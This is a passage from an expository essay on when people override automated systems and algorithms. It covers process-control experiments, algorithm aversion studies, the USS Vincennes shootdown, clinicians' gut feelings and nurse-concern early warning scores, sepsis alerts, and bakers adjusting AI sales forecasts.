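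Gao and Lee added a threshold to the expression, because operators do not switch every time one rating passes the other. Suppose the threshold is 2 points. An operator using automatic control who rates trust at 6 and self-confidence at 7 has a preference of −1 and leaves the controller on. If a fault cuts trust to 4, the preference drops to −3 and the operator takes over. Trust must then rise above 9 before the operator hands control back, unless self-confidence falls.

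Following this expression is sensible if the two ratings reflect how well the controller and the operator perform, but often they do not. In Lee and Moray (1992), *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators correctly switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when continuing by hand led to a catastrophic failure. Effort does not explain this, since engaging the automatic controller took no more keystrokes than a manual command.

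One possible cause is a lack of information. Gao and Lee point out that people can judge some machines only while using them. Someone who distrusts a photocopier's automatic sorter and sorts the pages by hand won't find out that a technician has repaired it. People can therefore keep distrusting a machine long after the reason for their distrust is gone.

Operators do not always favour manual control. Gao and Lee found that they favoured automatic control in a later version of the plant, where every run began on automatic. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated a related pasteuriser experiment that Bonnie Muir and Moray had published in 1996, and their participants also used automatic control more than manual. The original results suggested that trust in a machine begins with faith in it and only later comes to depend on how dependable and predictable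 it is. The new results did not fit that order, and FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. This casts doubt on the account of how trust develops, but the replication did not test the expression above.

The expression holds only if people use a machine in proportion to the trust they report. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army laboratory report, say it is still unclear how closely reported trust matches actual use. Self-confidence may be the more useful of the two ratings. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, cite research in which people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to accept contrary advice from an AI, however confident they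 were in the AI. They add that people's confidence in their own answers rarely matches their accuracy.

Trust in a machine also depends on things that have little to do with how good it is. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a picture-recognition test with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Participants chose a picture, saw the aid's suggestion, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. A failure also reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake either way. People are therefore likely to lose more trust in an aid when its mistake misleads them than when they ignore it.

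### Betting on oneself after seeing a model err

The plant experiments involved faults, so taking over was sometimes right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied a statistical model that worked as intended and predicted better than people, but still made mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. The model used the same details, so participants had no context that it lacked.

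Before the main task, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. They had to choose before seeing any of the ten, so their reasons could not concern a particular student, and the choice tested little besides vague confidence.

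Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. In the ten paid forecasts, the model came within 5 percentiles of the truth about 18 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for participants. The same pattern appeared when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where human forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error.

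People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was above 3 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. Average confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.6 whether or not they had seen their own errors. Seeing the model's errors therefore made people about equally confident in the model and themselves. By Lee and Moray's expression, they should have had no preference, but most people with equal confidence in both chose the human forecasts.

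Unrealistic expectations may have contributed. In one of the airline studies, participants with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get about 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right and the participants got 2. Practice lowered these estimates, but they remained far too high. People also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This could not have helped them in the business school task, because they received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts.

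Self-confidence also changed with the difficulty of the target. In the second study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth and others by stricter rules. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 against 2.7) and less willing to use the model, though both groups had about the same confidence in the model. An easier target is a poor reason to prefer one's own forecast, because it makes the model more likely to succeed too.

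But self-confidence cannot be the whole explanation. In the last study, participants could bet on either the model's forecasts or a stranger's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose the model. They did bet on it more often than participants in another experiment, who chose between the model and their own forecasts, though this compares two separate experiments.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

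Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This happened when they guessed a person's weight from a photograph, forecast the popularity of songs or predicted whether two people would be attracted to each other.

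Part of the conflict comes from how researchers cite the earlier work. Logg and colleagues note that it is often cited as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, when it studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model's results were more confident in it than in human forecasts, which agrees with the later finding. The two sets of experiments differ mainly in what participants knew about the algorithm's mistakes.

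Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of the later experiments, the alternative was another adviser. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. The tasks also differed, since participants who revise an estimate can keep part of their own judgement, whereas those in the 2015 studies had to choose one forecaster over the other.

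Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This matters most in workplaces, where the person who can override the system is usually experienced, has watched it fail and is comparing it with their own judgement. All three conditions make people less willing to rely on an algorithm. A survey showing that the public likes algorithms would therefore be little help in predicting how a plant operator or a doctor will use one.

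### The airliner that a warship's crew thought was descending

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached. The plane was actually an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

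The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar with combat computers, had measured the climb correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the data tapes with what crew members remembered. Altitudes are in feet and distances in nautical miles.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
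|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 miles, when the first missile left | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800; 6,000 to 7,000 |
| 8 miles, when it hit | 13,500 | 7,800; 7,000 |

One operator remembered the aircraft descending about 4,000 feet, from 12,000 feet at 25 miles to 7,800 at 10 miles, when it had actually climbed by more than that. Yet he had apparently been broadcasting warnings to the aircraft that gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, then 9,000 feet. He said of the 7,800 figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

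Faulty memory afterwards cannot be the full explanation, because before the captain fired, at least one petty officer was calling out a falling altitude when his own console would have shown it rising. The investigators put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. A Navy medical team that examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects a certain course of events and misreads or rejects information that does not fit.

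The expectation had built up over several days. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airfield from which the airliner took off. American ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. That record could easily have made an airliner seem unlikely, although it covered only aircraft the ships had chosen to challenge. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the control centre in Oman in a single week.

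Within about three minutes of take-off, an operator saw an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Aegis tapes show that the airliner sent only a civilian-type signal throughout. The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the aircraft on the large shared screen. Everyone could see the label, but the screen could not show altitude in real time. They had to look at a smaller display for the altitude, which might have made them doubt the label.

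Other observations then seemed to support the guess. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. It was 3 or 4 miles from the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. Neither observation was much more likely for an attacker than for an airliner. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

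The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers said his confidence in key members of the team was as high as it could be, and he normally left them to read the displays. This general confidence in colleagues came from working together, and it would have been just as strong whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. The ship had never been in combat before that day, so the team's record came from exercises and patrols.

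A competing explanation for the reported descent is that the crew confused two aircraft's track numbers. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474. The computer had since given the airliner the number 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet far away. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The official tapes partly support this explanation. One operator briefly selected track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the crew later reported for the airliner. But the petty officer remembered calling out altitudes with ranges of 11 miles and less, which cannot have belonged to that jet. The confusion may have started or strengthened the mistake without accounting for all of it.

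On either explanation, the crew acted on what colleagues said and did not look at Aegis's altitude reading. This was not an override in the usual sense, because no one argued that the reading was wrong, and Aegis, which could not identify types of aircraft, never concluded that this one was an airliner. Self-confidence can therefore lead people to disregard a machine without consciously deciding to reject it, and a log of overrides would miss such a case.

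Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had under five minutes to decide. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that a captain relying only on the system's data might not have fired. Crowe's point is fair, but airliners normally climb steadily after take-off, so knowing that the aircraft was doing so would have added weight to the officer's warning.

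Too much trust in the machine also played a part. David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had judged from the aircraft's gradual climb that it was an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture. The radar did, but Carlson had no way of knowing that Rogers's advisers were not using it.

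### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing people their own record beside the machine's, the obvious remedy for misplaced self-confidence, did not make them more likely to choose the machine. Dietvorst and colleagues' third group saw both forecasts and the correct answer on the screen after each practice case. Across the five studies, the model did better than the human in practice for 610 of the 741 participants who saw both, yet these participants were among the least likely to choose it. Even those who saw the model outperform them used it less than people who had not seen its results, though in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been chance.

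Participants who saw their own results as well as the model's thought better of the model but did not use it more. In the first study, they guessed that it would be within 5 percentiles of the truth 37 per cent of the time, while those who saw only the model's results guessed 28 per cent. That difference could have been chance, but a similar one in the last study was statistically significant. The screen showed one case at a time, so participants had to keep score in their heads. A running total of the participant's and the model's errors might work better, but these studies did not test one.

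A more successful remedy is to give people some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; in print 2018), participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so a designer can allow only small changes and keep most of the algorithm's accuracy. People who could make changes were also more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm later.

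A tight limit on how much people can change a machine's conclusion suits those whose only reason is vague confidence, because they have little to add. It would be a mistake where people may know something the machine doesn't, since a fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example can call for a large change. A system could let people make small changes freely and ask for a checkable reason before a large one.

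Better displays can also help people notice when a machine's performance changes. Gao and Lee had 24 people run the later version of the pasteuriser. Half heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant, and the others heard noise unrelated to it. With the informative sound, operators' trust matched the controller's performance better and adjusted faster after a fault. No group worked in silence, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to listen to meaningless noise. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe similarly recommended that the Navy examine ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

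Wolczynski and colleagues propose that a system should offer advice only when it is worth the effort of considering. Their program learns when a particular person tends to accept contrary advice, and withholds its advice when acceptance is unlikely. It improved the combined decisions of person and machine in tests, but the people were simulated. One drawback is that people who are confident but wrong are the least likely to accept a correction, so the program would often not offer them one.

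## Doctors and nurses who feel that something is wrong

Unlike vague confidence, a gut feeling comes in some cases and not in others, so it could carry information even if nobody can explain it. Researchers can check this in medicine, because it usually becomes clear within days whether a patient who worried a doctor or nurse was seriously ill. They have asked family doctors to record their gut feelings about sick children, and hospital nurses to rate their worry about patients. They have also built a system that infers nurses' worry from how the nurses keep records.

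### An uneasy doctor and a reassuring examination

Roughly 1 in 200 children who see a family doctor has a serious illness, and often the typical signs have not yet appeared. In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied 3,890 children and teenagers in Flanders, Belgium, who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician about an illness that had begun in the previous five days.

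At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness seemed serious, based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling, which the researchers defined as an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Doctors could answer "present", "absent" or "unsure", and the researchers counted "unsure" as present. Only 21 children had a serious infection, meaning that they spent at least 24 hours in hospital with an illness such as pneumonia, a kidney infection or meningitis.

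In 3,369 cases, the doctor's clinical impression was that the child's illness was not serious. Six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of the six, and with 44 of the 3,363 others, which gives the feeling a likelihood ratio of 25.5. Among 10,000 such children, about 18 would have a serious infection. If doctors acted on their gut feelings, they would catch 6 of the 18 and raise about 131 false alarms.

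These doctors were departing from their own assessment of the child. No software had offered a conclusion, so the figures do not show how often a doctor's feeling is right when it contradicts an alert. A program might also have already picked up the same signs, and the feeling would then add less.

A ratio of 25.5 is high, but serious infection is so rare among children who seem mildly ill that the odds are still 22 to 1 against it when a doctor has the feeling. By the break-even sum, acting on the feeling is worthwhile only if missing a serious infection does more than 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to accept when acting means examining the child again or ringing a senior colleague, but harder when it means sending the child to hospital. Van den Bruel and colleagues warn that emergency departments could see many unnecessary visits if inexperienced doctors referred every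 child they felt uneasy about. They recommend a full examination, advice from someone more experienced, and careful instructions to the parents in case the child gets worse.

The ratio depends on two children, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. If the doctor had felt nothing about one of the two children, the ratio would have been about 13. The ratio for all 3,890 children, 22.4, is firmer because doctors had the feeling about 13 of the 21 with serious infections. But doctors also referred children more often when they felt uneasy, and further tests in hospital may have led to some of the admissions counted as confirming the feeling.

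Doctors did not always act on the feeling. They sent nine of the 21 seriously ill children home after the first visit, and in four of those cases they had felt that something was wrong. One was a five-year-old with a normal temperature who was drowsy and did not laugh. The doctor suspected a virus, but the child had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

### What sets off the feeling

The researchers looked for features on the forms that were more common when a doctor felt uneasy in spite of a reassuring clinical impression, rather than asking the doctors to explain their feelings. The odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high when a parent was concerned that this illness was different from earlier ones, after the researchers allowed for other features. The estimate for convulsions was even higher, but it came from so few children that the true figure could be anywhere between about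 4 and 1,070. Weight loss, fast breathing and the absence of laughter also made the feeling more likely, but a high temperature did not.

A parent has seen the child through every earlier illness, which the doctor usually has not, so some of these gut feelings may have come from missing context that the parent could put into words. However, the study's instructions described a mother who seemed unusually anxious as a possible source of a gut feeling. Doctors who noticed such a mother therefore had a reason to record a gut feeling, which may have strengthened the link.

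The recorded features together explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could come from cues the form did not cover, differences between doctors, or chance. Gut feelings could also be misleading. Doctors were less likely to feel uneasy about a child with diarrhoea, although diarrhoea in a young child can be a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

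More experienced doctors had gut feelings less often, but their feelings were no more accurate. For each extra year since medical school, the odds that a doctor had a feeling separate from their assessment fell by 5 per cent. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn which cues trouble them and start to include those cues in their assessment. A senior doctor may look at a limp, unsmiling child and conclude that the illness is serious, while a junior doctor may find nothing wrong on examination but still worry.

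Later studies of children are less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, which also covered serious bacterial infections, found that gut feeling was of limited use in predicting them, especially when it came from trainee paediatricians. Parents' concern was of little use too, but a doctor's sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no such infection.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs at 244 general practices in England. Doctors and nurses who had a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for the signs and symptoms that went with the feeling, it did not predict whether a child would come back with a worse illness. This may be because the extra treatment stopped some children from getting worse,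 or because the feeling only reflected signs such as wheezing and fast breathing, which a program could use directly. The Flemish study cannot rule out the second explanation, because it compared the feeling with the doctor's overall verdict and not with a formula that used every sign on the form.

### Nurses who worry about a patient

Hospital wards usually have a formula, called an early warning score, that adds points for abnormal heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, temperature and consciousness. Staff are meant to call for help when the total is high. The score can miss an emergency that barely changes these measurements. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient who is having a heart attack but scores below 5 on the scale used in Britain.

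Many hospitals let nurses call for help because they are worried about a patient, even if the patient's early warning score is normal. This gives nurses the authority to override a reassuring score without naming a reason. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning systems often include worry as a criterion, but that its meaning is not always clear.

Nurses can often explain afterwards part of why they were worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier research and sorts 37 signs behind nurses' worry into ten groups. Many of the signs appeared before the vital signs changed, though most of the studies looked back at patients who had already deteriorated. A Dutch worry score based on this work has nine items, which include agitation, pain, a patient who says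 they feel worse and a recovery that is not going as expected, but also the nurse's own subjective observation.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured nurses' worry directly. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rated each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again if their view changed. A rating of 0 or 1 meant the patient was not deteriorating, and 2 to 4 indicated increasing worry. The ratings covered 3,185 patients over 31,159 shifts. The table compares the results with those for the Flemish doctors.

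| Sign | Outcome | Risk beforehand | Likelihood ratio | Risk given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's gut feeling despite a reassuring impression | Serious infection | 0.18% | 25.5 | 4.3% |
| Nurse's worry rated 3 or 4 | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.15% | 17.8 | 2.6% |
| Nurse's worry rated 4 | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.15% | 40.4 | 5.8% |

A nurse's worry may have helped cause the transfer it predicted. When the rating rose to 3 or 4 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician in at least 97 per cent of cases, and that call could lead to a transfer. Nurses also knew the patients' vital signs, so the ratings mix unexplained worry with ordinary reasoning. Romero-Brufau and colleagues say their study could not separate the two.

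As a more independent check, reviewers who had not seen the ratings examined the records of 492 patients whom nurses had thought might be deteriorating. They confirmed 380 of the cases, or 77 per cent. The rate was 79 per cent for nurses with more than a year's experience and 68 per cent for newer nurses. Experience may have helped because ward nursing fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Ward nurses watch their patients for hours and soon see what happens, whereas a family doctor may never hear how a child's illness turned out.

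Clinicians often did not come to the bedside even when nurses were most worried. They came in 38 per cent of cases when the rating rose to 3, and in 43 per cent when it rose to 4.

### A score built from nurses' habits

On paper charts, a nurse could clip a coloured sheet to the front or circle a worrying number in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records have no equally visible signal, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments where nurses write down their concerns. But nurses also check a patient more often, and at odd hours, when they are worried, and the electronic record keeps the time of every entry.

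*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes an early warning system that uses these traces. CONCERN counts how often nurses record vital signs, comment on them and write notes. It also tracks what the notes contain, when nurses give medicines that a doctor has approved for use as needed, and when they withhold a medicine. It adds these up over the past 12 hours and accounts for the time of day. The score includes the fact that a nurse chose to measure a patient's heart rate, but not the heart rate itself.

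The researchers set the weights by fitting a statistical model to past records, to find which patterns came before a death, a cardiac arrest, sepsis, an emergency call or an unplanned move to intensive care. They chose a simple model partly because clinicians wanted to understand it. Doctors and nurses see a coloured icon beside each patient's name. Red, for 2 to 3 per cent of patients, means the patient is showing signs of deterioration. Yellow, for 20 to 25 per cent, means a raised risk without clear signs yet, and the designers consider it arguably the most important colour. Clicking on the icon shows the factors behind the score and its course over three days. On past records, an earlier version was about as accurate as a common vital-signs score but gave its warning 42 hours sooner.

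Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, measured how much nurses' habits add to vital signs in predicting death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. They used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. Their F-measure combines the two percentages in the table into one number, where 1 is perfect.

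| Information used | Deteriorating patients flagged | Flagged patients who deteriorated | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-signs score | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Vital signs and recording habits | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

Adding data on nurses' habits to the model roughly doubled the share of alarms that were correct, although the study's discussion gives a threefold increase. The combined model still missed 72 per cent of the patients who deteriorated. It was simpler than CONCERN because the database did not include the time of day. Frequent entries may also reflect a doctor's order or a ward rule as well as a nurse's unease.

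The main test of CONCERN was a year-long trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned whole hospital units to show the icon or not, because clinicians move between patients and could have used what they learned from the score on patients in the comparison group. According to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, the trial covered 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the icon, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital, against 0.95 per cent in units without it, a difference of one death for every 250 admissions.

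Wan and colleagues give published estimates of a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death and an 11.2 per cent shorter stay. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that stays were more than half a day shorter and that the risk of sepsis fell by 7.5 per cent. Patients in units with the icon were also about 25 per cent more likely to move to intensive care.

The researchers had set out to reduce unplanned transfers to intensive care, so the increase looks like a bad result. But since fewer patients died, the most likely explanation is that doctors moved some patients in time to save them. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, welcomed the findings in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* but asked whether a patient rescued so early would have needed rescuing at all. The trial cannot show that for any individual patient.

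The trial did not separate gut feeling from concern that nurses could explain, either. A nurse who checks a patient every hour may have an excellent reason and be able to state it. Staff in the units with the icon also had training and knew they were using a new system. The trial is strong evidence that showing nurses' concern to colleagues can save lives, but weaker evidence about concern that nobody can explain.

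### Alerts that clinicians set aside

Other hospital systems have used clinicians' suspicions by accident. The Epic Sepsis Model, in a widely used American record system, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a test of the model on 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 87 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure fell to 62 per cent when researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently responding to tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

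CONCERN also relies on staff behaviour, but it alerts one person to another's concern. A doctor who sees its yellow icon may learn that a nurse has been checking the patient all night, whereas a sepsis alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered a blood culture adds nothing. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

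Doctors often set automated sepsis alerts aside. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) examined the 2019 records of 1,922 children at one hospital. An alert fired for 659 of them on admission, and doctors treated only 54 of those as having sepsis. But 80 per cent of the children with an alert had a blood culture, so doctors did not simply ignore the other alerts.

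Staff also suspected sepsis in 35 children who had no alert. Nine of these (26 per cent) moved to a higher level of care within a day, compared with 4 per cent of the children with an alert. This suggests that staff recognised very ill children whom the software had missed, although the same staff also decided which children to move. Laboratory results give less support, since cultures grew bacteria in 9 per cent of the children whom staff suspected and 15 per cent of those with an alert. The study's sensitivity and specificity do not settle the matter, because they imply about 230 alerts, not 659.

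*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether such overrides are right. The researchers' system flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying so that doctors would discuss the patients' wishes with them. Doctors could record whether they agreed with each alert, and they disagreed with 15.7 per cent of the 1,830 they answered. The researchers tested two ways of narrowing the list of high-risk patients. One kept only the patients whose alerts the doctor agreed with, and the other ignored the doctor's answer and raised the cut-off score from 25 to 50 per cent. Both predicted deaths within 30 days only slightly better than chance. Using the doctors' answers identified more of the patients who died but also produced more false alarms.

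These doctors' judgement therefore added little beyond what a stricter cut-off could achieve. They disagreed with the model more often about younger and less severely ill patients, but it had probably already taken age and severity into account. However, the comparison included only patients with high scores, which left doctors little room to improve on the score.

Some clinicians who reject an alert have a specific objection. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who refused to give a patient fluids after an AI sepsis alert because the patient had a dialysis catheter. Failing kidneys may be unable to clear extra fluid. Other clinicians may be reacting to alerts in general rather than to the patient. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, alert fatigue was the factor most closely linked to the strength of nurses'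 intention to override AI alerts. The survey did not measure how they responded to real alerts.

*Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* found that when a warning score meant they should call for help, some nurses gathered more information first. They rarely wrote this down, so a colleague reading the record could not tell a careful pause from neglect. The study mentions a version of the score that nurses can adjust to match their clinical judgement, apparently without making patients less safe. These adjustments would leave a record that designers could compare with patients' outcomes.

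### Bias and changes in behaviour

A gut feeling that nobody can explain may also contain undetected prejudice. Parents' concern strongly influenced the Flemish doctors, but a parent who speaks little of the doctor's language may struggle to explain that this illness is different. In the English study, one of the signs that went with a gut feeling was pallor, which is harder to see on dark skin. Doctors could therefore be less likely to have a gut feeling about some children than about others who are equally sick. Van den Bruel and colleagues did not report whether the feeling worked equally well for different groups.

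A system that learns from nurses' behaviour could repeat such differences on a larger scale. If nurses check one group of patients less often than others who are just as ill, CONCERN will give that group lower scores. Rossetti and colleagues looked for racial disparities in their model and adjusted the scores to reduce them, which is an advantage over a private hunch that nobody can inspect or correct. But some of the events the model learned to predict, such as emergency calls and transfers to intensive care, also depend on staff noticing that a patient is ill. If staff overlook a patient, both the score and the outcome may look reassuring. Deaths and cardiac arrests are less affected by this problem, so a hospital should check the scores against those two outcomes separately for each group.

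CONCERN also depends on nurses working as they did when the researchers fitted the model. Gleason points out that recording habits differ between hospitals, units and individual nurses, and that nurses on a busy shift may take vital signs on time but enter them late. The score could then lag just when patients are sickest. UCSF CODEX also quotes her as saying that relatives, doctors and care assistants can all prompt the extra entries. That does no harm if their concern is justified, but readers cannot tell from the score whose concern it reflects.

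The score may change the behaviour it measures. A nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks may raise the next score even though the patient has not changed. Another nurse may check a patient with a green icon less often, which would keep the icon green. Nurses who know how the system works could also add entries to attract a doctor's attention. Gleason thinks this might even make the system more effective, and it would be reasonable for a nurse whose calls go unanswered. But if many nurses did it for every patient they had doubts about, a yellow icon would soon be a weaker warning sign.

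A new rule or device could cause a more sudden failure. If a hospital doubled the required number of checks, or bought monitors that filed readings automatically, the number of entries would rise even if no nurse was more worried. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the method can work across hospitals with different habits, but not that it would keep working after such a change within one hospital. The trial's protocol included periods in which the program would calculate scores without showing them to anyone. Hospitals could repeat this periodically to check whether the hidden scores still predict deaths, and refit the model if they don't. They could also combine the score with vital signs, which are less easily affected by changes in record-keeping.

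The alternative is to ask nurses how worried they are, as the Mayo Clinic did. A rating from 0 to 4 is easy to interpret, and its meaning does not change when the hospital buys new monitors. Nurses returned 93 per cent of the expected forms during the study. Over years of daily use, though, they could start to fill in a compulsory rating without thinking, the way prescribers pick a reason just to close a medication alert.

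## Bakers, retail planners and warehouse packers who change the system's instructions

Bakers know by closing time how much bread is left, while a hospital may need days to learn whether a nurse was right to worry. Shops and warehouses make similar decisions thousands of times a day and record the system's instruction, the employee's change and the result, so researchers can study overrides in very large numbers. In most of these studies, overrides did not make forecasts more accurate on average. But some overrides helped considerably, and a shop can still earn more money with a less accurate forecast.

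### Forecast errors and lost sales in bakeries

Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, analysed more than 1.4 million sales forecasts at one bakery business over 69 months, during which the business introduced an AI forecasting system. Staff soon began to rely on the system, and forecasts became more accurate. When staff overrode the system, they increased the forecast error on average.

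Beese and Fahse (2023), in *Modern Centaurs*, also found that people who changed an AI system's sales forecasts consistently made them less accurate. At first, participants underestimated the system and overestimated how much they could improve on it. They soon came to rate the system more highly and changed their behaviour, and the combined forecasts improved. This differs from the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, perhaps because these participants had longer to compare the system's forecasts with their own.

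Bakers have better reasons for overriding than these results suggest, according to Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*. They combined almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews, and concluded that bakers overruled the system deliberately, using local and sensory information that it did not consider. A baker might know that the street outside will be closed tomorrow, which is missing context that a colleague could check. Judging by touch how a batch of dough will turn out is closer to tacit knowledge. The bakers also had motives that were central to their craft but conflicted with economic efficiency. For instance, a baker whose aims differ from the system's might keep making a traditional loaf that few customers buy.

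Both findings can be true, because bakers can have useful information and still make forecasts worse on average. Suppose they make ten well-informed changes that each remove 10 rolls of error, and 40 needless changes that each add 3. The total error rises by 20 rolls, even though one change in five reduces it. Changes made for the sake of the craft, rather than to improve the forecast, may increase the error further. Bakers explained in interviews why they overrule the system, but their explanations do not establish that each decision was a good one.

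Forecast error can also be a poor measure of how well a bakery is doing. The system that Fahse and Schmitt studied aimed to reduce unsold bread by reducing forecast error. Its forecasts fell over time and so did sales, probably because a shop cannot sell what it has not baked. Suppose 100 customers want a croissant, which sells for €2 and costs €0.50 to make. The system forecasts 90 sales, but the baker overrides it and bakes 110. Both numbers are off by 10, but baking 110 earns €145 and baking 90 would have earned €135, even if the 10 leftover croissants are thrown away.

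| Croissants baked | Sold | Forecast error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, following the system | 90 | 0 | €135 |
| 110, following the baker | 100 | 10 | €145 |

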